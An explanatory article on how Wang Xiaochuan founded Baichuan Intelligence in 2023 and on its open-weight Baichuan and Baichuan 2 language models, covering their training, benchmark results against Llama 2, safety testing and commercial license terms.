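# Wang Xiaochuan's founding of Baichuan and its open-weight models of 2023

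## Why Wang Xiaochuan started a large-model company after ChatGPT

Baichuan Intelligence is a Beijing company that develops large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Wang Xiaochuan, who had built the Chinese search engine Sogou, announced the company on April 10, 2023, 131 days after the American firm OpenAI released ChatGPT. That summer Baichuan published several models for anyone to download, but not its largest one. Journalists later counted it among China's "AI tigers", a few well-funded start-ups trying to match OpenAI. Today it works mainly on AI for medicine.

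### Language models, open and closed

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers collect an enormous amount of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and train the model to predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right tokens more likely. Over hundreds of billions of tokens, the model learns grammar, many facts and some ability to reason. Developers give a model's size in parameters, so "7B" means 7 billion parameters. More parameters generally allow a better model, but it costs more to train and run.

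At this point the developers have a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may continue with more questions. The developers then train it a second time, on examples of good answers and on human judgments of its own attempts, to turn it into a chat model that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. OpenAI had described this method in a paper on an earlier model, InstructGPT, but did not publish how it made ChatGPT.

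ChatGPT made large language models usable by anyone who could type a question. It had a million users within seven days and more than 100 million a month within two months, according to TMTPost (2023), a Chinese business news site. A newcomer in early 2023 therefore had proof of demand and knew the outline of the method, but not the details.

A company that has trained a model can keep its parameters, also called weights, on its own servers and give customers access through a website or a paid interface. Such a model is closed, as ChatGPT's was. The company can instead publish the weights. Anyone can then download the open-weight model, run it on their own machines and train it further on their own data, and the developer cannot switch it off. Publishing weights is not enough to make a model open source in the strict sense, which requires a license to use, change and share the work for any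 purpose. The developer may still withhold the training data and forbid some uses. Baichuan and the press mostly used the term "open source" for open-weight models.

### From search to sleep research

Wang studied computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing, earning a doctorate, and won a gold medal at the 1996 international olympiad in informatics. He started Sogou inside the internet company Sohu in 2004 and became its chief executive in 2010, according to Tech Buzz China's *WANG Xiaochuan (王小川)* (2026), a researcher's profile of him. Sogou never overtook its main rival, Baidu, which had started several years earlier. TechNode's *If you focus you'll think up a hundred ways to solve a problem* (2018) recounts that the software company Qihoo 360 nearly bought Sogou in 2010 and again in 2013. Wang listed Sogou on the New York Stock Exchange on November 9, 2017.

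By then Sogou's work on language went well beyond search. One of its most popular products was an input method, software that turns phonetic typing into Chinese characters by working out which characters the user most likely means. This is a simpler task related to predicting the next token. After Sogou's listing raised $585 million, Dai and Chen reported in *Chinese search engine Sogou works on lip reading, divorce advice* that the company was concentrating on language processing as a step towards broader AI, even where that meant competing with Google. It was in no hurry to make money from the new applications.

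That plan lost its independence when Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, took over Sogou. The deal closed on September 24, 2021, at $9 a share (Fan, 2021, *Sogou finalizes merger with Tencent*). Wang, then 43, stepped down on October 15 after 11 years as chief executive, and Caixin's *Tech Insider* (2021) reported that he would continue to advise the company.

In his farewell letter to Sogou's staff, Wang wrote that life sciences had held his curiosity for twenty years, and that he would find the next twenty more meaningful if he could contribute to medicine and public health. Ge quoted the letter in *Sogou founder Wang Xiaochuan steps down as CEO following acquisition by Tencent* and added that Sogou under Wang had already invested in Chunyu Doctor, a telemedicine platform, and in a traditional Chinese medicine service.

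Even earlier, in March 2016, Wang took part in a public conversation about AI and the boundaries of life with the founder of a Chinese medicine company. According to the Boao Forum for Asia's summary of the session, *人工智能* (2016) ("Artificial Intelligence"), he defined life as having fairly stable traits and the ability to copy itself. This was an unusual subject for the head of a search engine, and it makes the farewell letter hard to dismiss as a polite way of leaving.

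After Sogou, Wang spent most of his time studying problems in life science with mathematical models, TMTPost reported. He also started a company, Five Seasons, to work on brain health and sleep, which raised money from venture capitalists and scientists' foundations. According to the newsletter Turing Post, he founded it in 2022 with Ru Liyun, Sogou's former chief operating officer. Five Seasons now sells a mat that lies under the sleeper and monitors sleep, with an AI assistant to interpret the results.

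### The founding, March and April 2023

Wang seems to have decided quickly to build language models. Pandaily's *Baichuan Unveils 3rd Large Model*, published in August 2023, relayed media reports that he made the decision within two weeks, after interest in large models surged in China in March. Turing Post, citing his post on Weibo, the Chinese counterpart of Twitter, says he already had the idea in February. Both accounts can be true if he considered the idea in February and committed to it in March.

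Zhipu AI, founded in 2019, and MiniMax were already well known when Wang started Baichuan, and he admitted that it was a latecomer compared with them.

Wang joined a rush of Chinese companies into language models, which Bloomberg News described in a June 2023 article that IEEE ComSoc, a society of communications engineers, reposted on its blog. "We all heard the sound of the starter pistol in the race," Wang told Bloomberg. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu who had moved to Tsinghua, said that investors sought him out almost daily in March, and he estimated that up to 50 Chinese firms were working on language models.

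He announced the company in an open letter on April 10. Ru Liyun, who had worked with him at Sogou, joined him as co-founder of Baichuan. Pandaily's *Sogou Founder Builds New Startup to Research Large-scale Model* (2023) reported on April 11 that Ru had come to Sogou in 2005 and risen to vice president and chief operating officer. Turing Post, however, found only Wang named as founder on Baichuan's website. Ru has since left the company.

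Baichuan started with $50 million. Wang told TMTPost that most of it came from him and his friends in the industry, and that a round open to other investors would follow soon. Dou (2023), in *Sogou Founder Sets Up USD50 Million AI Startup*, also reports that institutional financing was still to come. So Wang did not depend on venture funds when he founded Baichuan, which matters for his later account of his motives.

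Wang first recruited people who had worked for him. Others came from Baidu, Huawei, Microsoft, ByteDance and Tencent, and he expected to have a team of 50 by the end of April. By August the team had 103 people, 70 to 80 percent of them technical. Chen Weipeng, who had run Sogou's search division, was the co-founder in charge of technology, and Hong Tao, Sogou's former marketing chief, had joined in late July to handle sales. Pandaily reported in August that Wang explained the return of former Sogou employees by saying they trusted one another and put rejoining the team first.

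Baichuan was already training a model with 50 billion parameters and making "smooth progress", according to Wang's Weibo statement, which TechNode summarised. This was the most surprising item in the April announcement, because the company was a few weeks old and had a few dozen employees.

Baichuan may have moved quickly partly because work on its first model began before the company was founded. TechNode's *Sogou founder unveils open source LLM in AI venture* (2023) reported that when Baichuan published the model in June, an employee told a reporter that the team had begun training it at Sogou. But this rests on a single unnamed employee, and Sogou had belonged to Tencent since 2021. TechNode did not explain for whom the work had begun, or whether any of it also went into the much larger 50-billion-parameter model.

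### The reasons Wang gave in 2023

Wang told TMTPost that ChatGPT had upset the division of labor that came out of the Industrial Revolution and would bring about another revolution by raising productivity. In the open letter, he wrote that he felt lucky to live in the early 21st century, with the internet revolution unfinished and the age of general AI arriving, and that the 131 days since ChatGPT's release had felt like a lifetime.

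None of this is much of an argument, and many founders were writing in that style in 2023. Wang was more specific in an early April interview that Pandaily recalled in August. He said that analogy and abstraction, such as sorting things into categories, are a more advanced part of human intelligence than logic, and that ChatGPT was quite good at them. This would explain why he saw ChatGPT as a break with earlier AI, since computers had always been good at logic, but this one seemed to be good at analogy and abstraction.

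His second reason was that his experience in search was relevant. "The search engine is a business very close to large models," he told TMTPost. In August he complained that people had forgotten that "search is also AI".

The claim has merit, though it also flattered him by presenting his twenty years at the second-placed search engine as a qualification. A search company gathers text from the whole web, removes duplicates and spam, judges which pages are worth reading and works out what badly phrased queries mean. Developers of language models need the first three skills to assemble their training data, and developers of a Chinese model need them particularly for Chinese pages. Search experience helps less with training one very large model across many chips at once, where the recruits from other companies presumably mattered more.

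In the letter, as translated by Pandaily, Wang also wrote that "Sogou's unfinished mission" could at last be achieved now that machines had mastered language. A language model can compose an answer itself instead of finding pages that may contain one, as a search engine does. Wang had spent his career trailing Baidu and had lost to it in search, and the change in technology gave him another chance to compete.

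Wang also wrote that many of his friends knew his technical idealism and encouraged him to create "China's OpenAI", and that engineers who heard of his interest in large models volunteered to join. TMTPost's version adds that some brought cash. The phrase "China's OpenAI" was common at the time, so it tells us little about Wang in particular. Dou named two other prominent entrepreneurs who had just declared a similar ambition: Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee. The ambition also had a commercial side. According to Bloomberg, ChatGPT and Google's rival chatbot Bard were effectively barred from China, so whoever built the Chinese equivalent would face no American competition in the world's largest internet market.

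The April reports closely agree on what the models would be used for. TechNode listed search, education and health care. TMTPost and Pandaily listed the same three in the same order, but added an item after search that Pandaily called "multimodal", meaning models that handle images or sound as well as text. The stated goal was to give the public easy access to knowledge and professional services.

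### The account he gave in 2025

In November 2025, long after Baichuan had turned to medicine, Wang gave a different account of why he started the company. He said he had wanted to work on medicine in 2023, but investors preferred general AI. The remark comes from a repost of a Chinese news report, so its exact wording is uncertain, but the gist is clear enough to check against what he and others said in 2023.

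Part of Wang's account holds up well. His interest in medicine predates 2025, since it appears in his farewell letter of 2021 and in Five Seasons, and arguably in the Boao conversation of 2016. What he said about investors is also plausible. According to Pandaily, a prominent venture capitalist told reporters in August 2023 that the market was unenthusiastic about models sold to businesses in a single industry, because it was hard to build a lasting advantage on data. Most funds would have seen medicine as such a case, though Wang disagrees. Tech Buzz China quotes him as saying that medical care "is not a vertical scenario", since any AI technology can be useful in it. Investors would quite likely have advised a founder seeking money for a medical model in spring 2023 to build a general one.

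The sequence of events fits less well. When the letter appeared, most of the money came from Wang and his friends, the institutional round had not opened, and Baichuan was already training a general model. Venture funds could hardly have talked him out of a medical company at that stage. Perhaps by "investors" he meant the friends who urged him to build China's OpenAI, or perhaps he was anticipating what the funds would want, but the statements of 2023 mention neither. He also already had a health company with venture money in it, and he set up Baichuan as a separate firm with a different purpose.

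In spring 2023, Wang spoke enthusiastically about search and language, and according to Pandaily he said his greatest motivation was the chance to build intelligent products with a team of idealists. Investors probably did prefer general AI that year, but his statements suggest that he did too. Most likely, medicine was one of several things he hoped a general model would make possible, and it became central to the founding story only after it had become the company's main focus.

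## What Baichuan released between June and September 2023

Baichuan published its first model on June 15, 2023, nine weeks after Wang's open letter. It then announced a larger closed model, and by September 6 it had published a second generation.

### The first generation

Baichuan trained Baichuan-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on about 1.2 trillion tokens of Chinese and English and released it on Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope. Peking University and Tsinghua began using it for research, according to Jiemian News' *Sougou founder Wang Xiaochuan joins large model race*.

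Baichuan said that Baichuan-7B used the same design as LLaMA, a family of models that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had released to researchers in February. But Meta had trained LLaMA mainly on English, and it did badly in Chinese. On C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam covering 52 subjects, guessing earns about 25 percent. LLaMA-7B scored 27.1 percent and Baichuan-7B scored 42.8. On MMLU, a similar exam in English, Baichuan-7B led by less, 42.3 to 35.1.

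Baichuan-13B followed on July 11, with 13 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. This time Baichuan released a chat model as well as the base model, reasoning that developers want a base to build on but most people want a model they can talk to. Each parameter normally takes up two bytes, so a model of this size needs about 26 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than the 24 on an Nvidia 3090, a graphics card for gamers. To make the model easier to run, Baichuan also published compressed versions that store each parameter in one byte or half a byte. These need about 13 or 7 gigabytes, and Baichuan reported almost no loss in quality.

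Baichuan called Baichuan-13B the best model of its size in both Chinese and English. Its results clearly supported this in Chinese, where the base model scored 52.4 on C-Eval and the best model Baichuan listed from another developer scored 38.8. The English results were much closer. On MMLU, Baichuan's base model scored 51.6 and its chat model 52.1, while Vicuna-13B, a chat model that researchers had built on LLaMA, scored 52.0.

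Baichuan announced a closed model, Baichuan-53B, on August 8 and began testing it as a product for businesses, Li reported in *Baichuan Intelligence releases third large model*.

### How a new company moved so quickly

Meta had already published LLaMA's design, the size of each model, and the amount of text each was trained on. Baichuan could therefore skip most of the experiments with model design and spend its time on data and engineering.

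The search team's experience mattered most in preparing the training data. Ecosyste.ms' *Baichuan-7B*, a copy of the notes that Baichuan published with its code, describes a mixture of open Chinese and English datasets, Chinese web pages the company had collected itself, and some higher-quality reference material. The team filtered out poor documents and sentences with hand-written rules and a scoring model. It then removed near-duplicates with locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar texts matching labels so software can find repeats without comparing every pair.

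Baichuan trained its models on about a thousand Nvidia A800 chips, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips to comply with American export rules. Each chip performed about 182 trillion operations per second, 58 percent of its theoretical maximum. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 5 × 10²² operations for Baichuan-7B. A thousand chips at that speed would finish in a little over three days, and would take about a week for Baichuan-13B.

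These are minimum times, since they leave out failed runs, experiments and competition for the chips, which several teams shared. But they suggest that computing did not limit the pace, as long as Baichuan had the chips. If training had begun at Sogou, as the employee said, the team probably gained more from having the data and software ready than from the computing already done.

Baichuan also chose an economical way to improve on LLaMA, keeping Meta's model sizes but training on more text. More training text adds a cost only once, while more parameters make the model more expensive every time someone uses it. Meta had trained LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B on 1 trillion tokens each, and Baichuan trained its first two models on 20 and 40 percent more.

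### What changed in Baichuan 2

Baichuan released the second generation of its models on September 6, again with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The company's technical report, *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), lists Wang and his co-founder Ru among its authors. According to the report, Baichuan trained both models on 2.6 trillion tokens, about twice as many as for the first generation. Meta had used 2 trillion for Llama 2, its successor to LLaMA, released in July.

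Baichuan nearly doubled the vocabulary, the list of distinct tokens the model uses, from 64,000 to 125,696. With a smaller vocabulary, a Chinese word may be split into several tokens, and each token takes computing time to process. The new vocabulary encoded the company's sample text in about 13 percent fewer tokens than the old one, and in fewer than half as many as Llama 2's. But a larger vocabulary also includes rarer tokens, which the model learns less well because they appear less often in training. Yang and colleagues describe their choice as a compromise between encoding text in fewer tokens and learning each token well.

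Before the main training runs, the team trained seven small models, from about 12 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 1 trillion tokens each. It recorded each model's final loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, and fitted a curve to the results:

$$L(C) = a \times C^{b} + L_{\infty}$$

Here *C* is the number of operations spent on training, *L*∞ is the loss that would remain however much computing the team used, and *a* and *b* describe how quickly the loss falls towards *L*∞. The team used the curve to predict the loss of the full-size models, and according to Yang and colleagues the prediction was accurate. Having a prediction made the expensive runs less risky, because the team would have known that something was wrong if the loss had come out well above the curve. However, the curve predicts only the loss, and a lower loss does not always bring a matching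 rise in exam scores.

Yang and colleagues report that the 7B model still had "ample room for further gains" from more training text, even after 2.6 trillion tokens. In their appendix, however, scores on C-Eval and MMLU seemed to level off after 2 trillion tokens, while mathematics scores kept rising.

To make the chat models, the team first trained the base models on more than 100,000 examples of good answers. It then had Baichuan 2 models of different sizes and at different stages of training write several answers to the same prompts, and used human judgments of those answers to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer. When the judges found one answer significantly better, the reward model picked the same one 81.5 percent of the time. When they were unsure, it did little better than chance. Finally, the team adjusted the chat models over 350 rounds to earn higher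 scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from their starting point. InstructGPT had been trained with the same general method.

For each size, Baichuan published the weights of a base model, a chat model and a compressed chat model, with code for running them. It also released 11 checkpoints of the 7B base model, saved after about 0.2 to 2.4 trillion tokens of training, which let researchers study how abilities develop as a model trains. Few developers published such checkpoints. Yang and colleagues had promised in their abstract to release all the checkpoints, but Baichuan listed none for the 13B model.

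Baichuan did not publish the training data, so nobody outside the company could repeat the training or look up what the data contained. Yang and colleagues name only broad sources, such as web pages, books, research papers and code, and give a chart of subject categories. The European Open Source AI Index's *Baichuan*, an entry in a database that grades models on openness, notes that the Baichuan 2 repository contains no code for training the model. The company had published training code for Baichuan-7B.

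### The comparison with Llama 2

At the launch, Wang said that Baichuan2-7B had surpassed Llama 2-13B on mainstream tasks in Chinese and English, according to TMTPost's *Baichuan Intelligence Claims Its Product Surpasses Meta’s Llama* (2023). That would have been impressive, since the Llama model is almost twice as large. Yang and colleagues give scores for both, in percent:

| Test | What it covers | Baichuan2-7B | Llama 2-13B | Baichuan2-13B |
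|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | School and professional subjects, in Chinese | 54.0 | 35.8 | 58.1 |
| CMMLU | Similar subjects and Chinese culture, in Chinese | 57.1 | 38.0 | 62.0 |
| Gaokao | China's university entrance exam | 47.5 | 30.8 | 54.3 |
| AGIEval | Exams written for people, in both languages | 42.7 | 32.3 | 48.2 |
| HumanEval | Short programming problems | 18.3 | 15.2 | 17.1 |
| MMLU | School and professional subjects, in English | 54.2 | 55.1 | 59.2 |
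| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks, in English | 41.6 | 47.0 | 48.8 |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems, in English | 24.5 | 28.9 | 52.8 |

Wang was right about Chinese, where Baichuan2-7B led the larger Llama 2-13B by a wide margin, but wrong about English, where Llama was slightly ahead on MMLU and clearly ahead on reasoning and mathematics. Baichuan2-7B also led in programming, but only by about five problems, solving about 30 of HumanEval's 164 to Llama's 25.

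Two medical licensing exams show the split more clearly because they cover the same profession in different countries. Baichuan2-7B scored 54.9 percent on the Chinese exam, compared with 29.7 percent for Llama 2-13B. On the American exam, it scored 32.7 percent, compared with 35.0 percent for Llama 2-13B.

Baichuan's case was much stronger when the models compared were the same size. Baichuan2-13B beat Llama 2-13B on all eight tests in the table. *Baichuan launches two AI-powered open-source LLMs* (Fan, 2023) claims that both new models scored higher than Llama 2 on MMLU and CMMLU, which is true if each is compared with the Llama 2 model of the same size.

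Baichuan ran most of these tests itself with its own tools, and small differences in how a question is presented can change a score by several points. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), from the developers of a rival Chinese model, gives much the same results from a rerun of three of the tests. Baichuan2-7B led Llama 2-13B by 57.0 to 38.8 on CMMLU and by 56.2 to 40.1 on C-Eval, but trailed it by 54.7 to 55.8 on MMLU. These scores are probably sound, because a competitor had no reason to inflate Baichuan's results.

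The 13B model's result in mathematics is more doubtful. GSM8K has training questions, which developers may use, and separate test questions. A model trained on neither set should predict both about equally well, and Llama 2-13B did, with a loss of 1.42 on each. For Baichuan2-13B, the InternLM2 team measured a loss of 1.13 on the test questions but 0.76 on the training questions, so the model had almost certainly been trained on the latter. The team found little sign that it had been trained on the test questions, since its loss on them was close to its loss on imitations written by GPT-4.

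Using the training questions was within the rules, and the InternLM2 team found even larger gaps for two models from the rival Qwen family. But Baichuan2-13B's lead of 52.8 to 28.9 over Llama 2-13B partly reflects preparation for this kind of question. Baichuan2-7B showed no such gap, which is odd because Yang and colleagues describe the same training data for both sizes. This difference may help explain why the larger model scored more than twice as high.

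Another outside test used questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark* (2023) reports that the Baichuan2-7B base model scored 27.2 percent on objective questions and LLaMA-7B scored 21.1 percent, a far smaller lead than Baichuan had found. Baichuan had set up its own test differently, keeping only questions with four options and, at least when testing its first model, putting five solved examples before each question. The Baichuan2-7B chat model scored 40.5 percent on the outside test, so the base model's low score may reflect trouble with the format as much as a lack of knowledge.

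### Safety training and how Baichuan tested it

Baichuan began with the training data, using rules and filtering models to remove violence, pornography, hate speech and similar material. The team also collected several million pages from hundreds of reputable sites, on subjects such as law, vulnerable groups and traditional virtues, and sampled them more often than ordinary pages during training.

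To make the chat models safer, ten experts with a background in internet security wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and the team prepared about 1,000 examples for a first round of safety training. The experts then directed 50 outside annotators, who attacked the resulting model and produced 200,000 more prompts. The team trained the models on answers to these prompts and used a reward model that covered both helpfulness and harmlessness. Yang and colleagues report that harmlessness improved substantially and helpfulness hardly changed.

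Baichuan built its own safety test to compare its chat models with others. Annotators wrote 1,400 prompts, a language model generated variations, and people cleaned up the results to give 10,000 prompts in each of seven categories. Baichuan2-13B-Chat averaged 97.5 percent, compared with 92.25 percent for Llama 2's 13B chat model.

Almost all of that gap comes from one category, "sensitive topics", where Baichuan's model scored 87.1 percent and Llama scored 53.4. Across the other six categories, Baichuan's model averaged 99.1 percent and Llama averaged 98.7.

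Yang and colleagues list racial hatred, international political issues, legal loopholes and relations between humans and AI as sensitive topics. Their sample prompts include whether humans or AI are smarter and "Do you support hegemonism?", which uses a term that Chinese officials often apply to American foreign policy. They do not explain what a safe answer to either would be. A Chinese company and an American one might well disagree about the hegemonism question, so the category may have measured agreement with Baichuan's view of politics as much as safety.

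*SafetyBench* (2023), an outside test, offers some evidence of Baichuan's safety. In English, Baichuan2-13B-Chat averaged 73.9 percent and Llama 2's 13B chat model 67.2. But the test is multiple-choice, so a model can do well by recognising the safe answer, even if it would write a harmful one when asked directly. The results also suggest that safety improved modestly between Baichuan's generations. According to TMTPost, the company advertised a 37 percent gain in safety at the launch, but the 13B chat model's score on SafetyBench's Chinese questions rose only from 75.6 to 78.2.

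Baichuan released the base models alongside the chat models. The base models' training data had been filtered, but they received none of the later safety training. On Toxigen, a test for hateful text about minority groups where lower is better, the 13B base model scored 11.5 and Llama 2-13B scored 13.2. Anyone could download a Baichuan base model and train it to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse anything. Outside developers could do the same with Baichuan-7B, and some made their own chat versions using people's conversations with ChatGPT.

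## What the license allowed and what it held back

Anyone could download Baichuan's open-weight models, but a business needed the company's written permission to use them. Baichuan charged nothing for this permission but decided who received it, and its published conditions later excluded the companies most likely to compete with it.

### Separate licenses for code and weights

Baichuan released the code for running its models under Apache 2.0, a standard license that lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the legal notices and mark their changes. It released the weights under its own agreements. The weights were the valuable part because replacing them would mean training a model again, whereas a competent programmer could replace the code.

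An early description of Baichuan 2 applied Apache 2.0 only to the source code. That wording is preserved in csdc-atl's *Baichuan 2 7B Chat*, the page of an outside developer that made compressed versions of the model. Baichuan later wrote that using the model itself required following both Apache 2.0 and the company's own agreement. Nvidia's *baichuan2-13b-chat*, a page where developers can try the model online, repeats this requirement. Someone who knew Apache 2.0 could easily conclude, wrongly, from the later wording that the weights were free for any use.

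### From Baichuan-7B to Baichuan 2

When Baichuan-7B came out in June 2023, Meta did not allow commercial use of LLaMA. Baichuan advertised "a more lenient open-source license" that did. SourcePulse's *Baichuan-7B by baichuan-inc*, an automated summary of the code repository, adds that businesses had to register and obtain written authorization. But the summary dates from after the release of Baichuan 2, and Baichuan edited its description of the model many times between June 15 and July 19, so the requirement may have applied from the first day or been added some weeks later.

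Baichuan published a separate agreement for Baichuan-13B in Chinese and English. It said the model was "fully open" for academic research, and that developers could use it commercially for free after applying by email and receiving official permission.

Baichuan kept this arrangement for the second generation. On launch day, September 6, MindSpore (2023), the developer community for Huawei's AI software, presented the new models as free for academic and commercial users. The description that csdc-atl copied tells business users to email Baichuan, register and ask for written authorization.

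The current description is stricter. In it, Baichuan tells companies to apply only if they meet three conditions:

- The products of the company and its affiliates have fewer than 1 million daily active users.
- Neither the company nor any affiliate is a provider of software services or cloud services.
- The company will not pass its license on to anyone else without Baichuan's permission.

Baichuan edited the description of Baichuan2-7B on launch day, then again on October 7 and December 19, 2023. The copy without the conditions is undated, but Baichuan most likely added them in one of the two later edits.

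Baichuan did not change the license agreement itself after launch day. The agreement's application form already asked whether the applicant was a cloud provider and how many daily users it had. So from the start Baichuan was collecting the information it would need to turn away cloud providers and companies with many users, though it had not yet announced that it would.

### The terms of the Baichuan 2 agreement

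By default, the agreement gives anyone who downloads the weights a free, revocable license for noncommercial use. If Baichuan revoked it, the downloaded model would still run, but anyone who kept using it would be infringing Baichuan's copyright. This matters much more to a company that has built a product on the model than to a student experimenting at home.

A company that wants to use the models in its business must register and obtain written authorization. Individuals cannot apply, so a freelance programmer with a paying customer would first have to set up a company. An approved applicant gets a worldwide license that is revocable and non-transferable. Nobody may use the models for military purposes.

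The agreement defines derivatives broadly, including both altered versions of the weights and any model trained on Baichuan 2's output. If a laboratory trained its own small model on 100,000 answers generated by Baichuan2-13B, that model would count as a derivative even though it contained none of Baichuan's weights, and the laboratory would need Baichuan's permission to sell it. Baichuan would have trouble enforcing this, because a model's answers look much like any other text once they are mixed into a training set.

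Anyone who publishes a derivative must label it "Baichuan Inside", which would advertise Baichuan wherever the derivative spread. Mainland Chinese law governs the agreement, so a foreign company that lost its license would have to argue its case under that law.

### Two invented applicants

A private clinic in Chengdu, for example, might want an app to answer patients' questions about appointments and aftercare. If the app had 3,000 users a day, and the clinic was a registered company that sold no software and had no large affiliates, it would meet all three conditions. The clinic would email its application and, if Baichuan approved, could use the model for free. It could train the model further on its own leaflets and run it on its own computer, without sending patients' questions to an outside company.

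The answer changes if the app is successful and the clinic wants to sell it to other clinics. The clinic would then look very much like a provider of software services, which the second condition excludes. If it installed the model on each customer's computer, it would also be passing on its license. A software company that planned from the start to sell such an app could not have applied under the published conditions, even if it had only ten users.

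A cloud company that wanted to offer Baichuan2-13B to its customers and charge by the token would fail the second condition whatever its size, and probably the third, since its customers would be building their own businesses on the model. Baichuan had an obvious reason to refuse, because it was developing a paid service around its closed models and a cloud company could have undercut it with a model it hadn't paid to train.

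The wording about affiliates widens the exclusion. A Tencent subsidiary with a few hundred users could not qualify, because Tencent also owns WeChat, and neither could any small company owned by Baidu, Alibaba or ByteDance. These groups had the customers and computing power to turn Baichuan's weights into a rival product, but the published conditions barred them all from using the weights commercially.

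### The cloud companies among the first customers

Yet Baichuan counted several of these companies as customers. On September 8, two days after the launch of Baichuan 2, TMTPost reported that more than 200 companies had applied for commercial licenses to its open-weight models. It named eight customers: Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, JD Technology, SF Technology, the server maker Inspur, the Agricultural Bank of China and the electric-car maker NIO. At least the first three would fail the later conditions, as would the bank, whose app has far more than a million daily users.

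This is partly because the report came out two days after Baichuan 2, so most of the applications must have concerned the first-generation models, for which Baichuan had advertised no limit on users and no exclusion of cloud companies. TMTPost also listed software and information technology among the applicants' industries. The public exclusion therefore came after these companies had become customers.

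Some of them probably had separate agreements as well. TMTPost listed Alibaba Cloud, Volcano Engine and Inspur a second time, as partners helping Baichuan put its models into use, alongside Huawei and the chip companies Qualcomm and Cambricon. A partner that helps distribute a model normally negotiates its own contract. Nvidia's page also suggests a separate agreement, because Nvidia sells cloud services and put Baichuan2-13B-Chat online for developers to try, which the three conditions would not allow without special permission. However, neither Nvidia nor TMTPost describes such a contract, so separate agreements remain an inference.

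If that is right, the conditions excluded cloud companies only from the free, standard license and left Baichuan to decide which ones it would deal with and on what terms. The figure of 200 counts applications, not approvals, and probably came from Baichuan. TMTPost wrote that the applicants had already put the models to practical use, but it gave no examples of what they had built.

### Compared with Llama 2 and Qwen

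Baichuan's advantage over Meta in licensing lasted about a month. On July 18, 2023, Meta released Llama 2 under a new license that allowed commercial use without an application. Only the handful of internet companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users on that date had to ask Meta for permission.

Alibaba followed in August with Qwen-7B. Under the *Tongyi Qianwen LICENSE AGREEMENT*, a business needs Alibaba's permission only if its product has more than 100 million monthly users.

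| Model | Released in 2023 | Business use | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February | Not allowed | Does not apply |
| Baichuan-13B | July | With written permission | None advertised |
| Llama 2 | July | Allowed without applying | 700 million a month |
| Qwen-7B | August | Allowed without applying | 100 million a month |
| Baichuan 2 | September | With written permission | 1 million a day, published later |

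Daily and monthly user counts are not directly comparable, because many people use a product only now and then. If a fifth of a product's monthly users open it on a given day, 1 million daily users correspond to 5 million monthly ones. On that assumption, Baichuan's limit was 1/20 of Alibaba's and 1/140 of Meta's.

Meta and Alibaba let companies below their limits start using their models immediately, and required only larger companies to ask permission. Baichuan required every company to apply, and those above its limit were not eligible. For a start-up with a few thousand users, having to apply was the bigger difference, because the company had to wait for an answer and then rely on a license that Baichuan could revoke.

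Baichuan let developers use its models' output to improve other language models, which Meta and Alibaba both prohibited, but it treated the resulting model as a derivative under its own terms. A university group could therefore train a smaller model on Baichuan 2's answers.

At the September launch, Wang called Baichuan 2 "more friendly and powerful" than Llama 2, according to TMTPost. Its license was not friendlier, at least for businesses. He may have meant that the model was friendlier to Chinese users, which was a reasonable claim. Baichuan 2 was much better in Chinese, and Meta's documentation for Llama 2 excluded languages other than English from the model's intended uses.

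### Security reviews and filings

Baichuan also asked users not to put its models into internet services that had not gone through "appropriate security reviews and filings". AI Business' *Baichuan-13B* quoted this request soon after that model came out in July, and linked it to the rules China was then preparing for generative AI. Under those rules, AI-generated content must not subvert state power, incite secession or disrupt social order.

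The rules took effect on August 15, 2023. They required a company whose service could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. *China's LLMs Open Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the rules more broadly as requiring government approval before a company releases a generative AI product to the public. TMTPost reported that Baichuan completed the filing for its model on August 31, as part of the first group of ChatGPT-like services cleared for public release.

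Baichuan's filing covered only its own service, so a company that built a public chatbot on the downloaded weights had to make its own filing. The rules cover services offered to the public. In the example of the clinic, they would not apply to a tool that only its staff used, but they might well apply to the app for patients. For a small company, the review could easily have been a greater obstacle than Baichuan's application form, and it would have been an obstacle with Llama 2 or Qwen too.

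Outside China, Baichuan's statement was more a request than a rule. The company "strongly" called on users not to harm national security or break the law, and said it had built no apps of its own on the open-weight models. It also refused all liability for problems arising from them, including data security, misuse and "public opinion risks". This left anyone running a service with the models responsible for the output. The risk was greatest with the base models, which had no safety training.

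### Was it open source?

Baichuan called all these models open source, but its license agreement does not meet the standard definition of the term, which is maintained by the Open Source Initiative, an American nonprofit. That definition rules out licenses that discriminate against groups of people or fields of work, including business. It also requires that the rights extend to everyone who receives a copy, without a further license. Baichuan's agreement excludes individuals from commercial licenses, bars military use and requires every business to apply for a license. The European Open Source AI Index notes that the initiative does not recognize the Baichuan 2 license.

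In 2024 the initiative published a second definition, for AI systems. Besides freely licensed weights, it requires the complete training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a similar system. Baichuan 2 does not meet this definition either. The European index rates the model's documentation somewhat too low. It lists no preprint and no information on the hardware or the sources of the data, but Baichuan published a technical report in September 2023 that describes the hardware and, in broad terms, the data sources.

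The argument for the looser usage is that a programmer needs the source code to change an ordinary program, but a developer needs mainly the weights to change a language model, and can train them further without seeing the original data. Baichuan published its weights, so researchers could study them, alter them and share the results without asking. They could not do this with ChatGPT, whose weights were not public. At the September launch, Zhang Bo, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, said that Chinese companies had applied their large models mostly in industry, and that academics needed open ones to work out why models make things up.

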